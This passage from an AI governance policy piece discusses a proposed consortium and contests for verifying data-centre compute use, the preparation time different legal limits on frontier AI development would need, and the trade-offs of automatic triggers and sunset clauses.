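The institute therefore wants CAISI and industry to set up a consortium for this work. The consortium would provide hardware for testing, since a good prototype cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and would eventually build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. It would also run competitions, the most ambitious of which would give each team a small cluster, have the teams sign mock agreements, and award prizes for cheating undetected or catching other teams that cheat. An earlier industry contest suggests that prizes can help. It paid out over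 $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs, and average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times, depending on the category.

Within one country, a government could start without any of this, since it can send in auditors and punish companies that lie. An agreement with China would be much harder, because neither side could rely on the other's courts. The institute thinks an international deal today would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and it warns that until better tools exist, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing.

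### How long would each limit take to prepare?

An alert tier is of little use if its response takes a year to set up. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could begin a simple form of pacing almost immediately by making developers use all their computing power to serve customers. But that would stop frontier development, which is too strong a response for the lower tiers. Those tiers need more precise limits, which take longer to prepare.

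| Limit | What a government needs first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator | A legal duty that covers automated research | California has a duty, but it doesn't cover this |
| Outside review | Reviewers with a right of access | METR has done reviews with companies' consent |
| Release freeze | A legal power to block a model | The government used an export law in June |
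| Cap on training runs | Records of all large runs | Could begin soon after a law passed, since large runs are hard to hide |
| Limit on research compute | Records of every use, auditors, and rules for related companies and stored data | A crude version could begin soon, but finer shares need trials |
| Minimum age for research models | Training dates, job logs and a working definition of AI research | Needs trials |
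| Limit on the speed of progress | Private tests and access to internal models | Existing measures disagree |
| Limit on risk | Several assessors with a common method | No common method exists |

Several limits require much of the same preparation. A government could vet auditors, agree on what they may see and test their access before it restricts anything. The AI Futures Project would also try out every limit in a mild form, partly because a trial would reveal loopholes while they did little harm. CAISI would need more people for this work, and the Institute for Progress recommends at least 184 staff and $84 million a year.

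Preparation time also affects when an alert should begin. If a limit takes six months to put in place and time horizons double every 3.6 months, models will handle tasks about three times as long by the time the limit starts. The government would therefore have to start preparing when time horizons were about a third of the level that worried it. If the limit were already prepared, the government could wait for much better evidence.

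To save more time, felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers that apply a limit as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold, or limits that tighten on a schedule unless officials override them. Both would act faster than a committee. But a faulty measurement could slow an industry by mistake, so automatic triggers suit mild limits that officials can quickly reverse.

Some people would rather not create these powers until they are clearly necessary. felipecalerof takes seriously the worry that a government with the power to slow AI will use it even when another tool would work better. By contrast, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that even people who don't favour an eventual worldwide halt, as Barnett and Scher do, should want governments to be able to restrict dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. A law could give the power an expiry date to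 guard against misuse, but developers would then know exactly when to have their spare chips and new algorithms ready.
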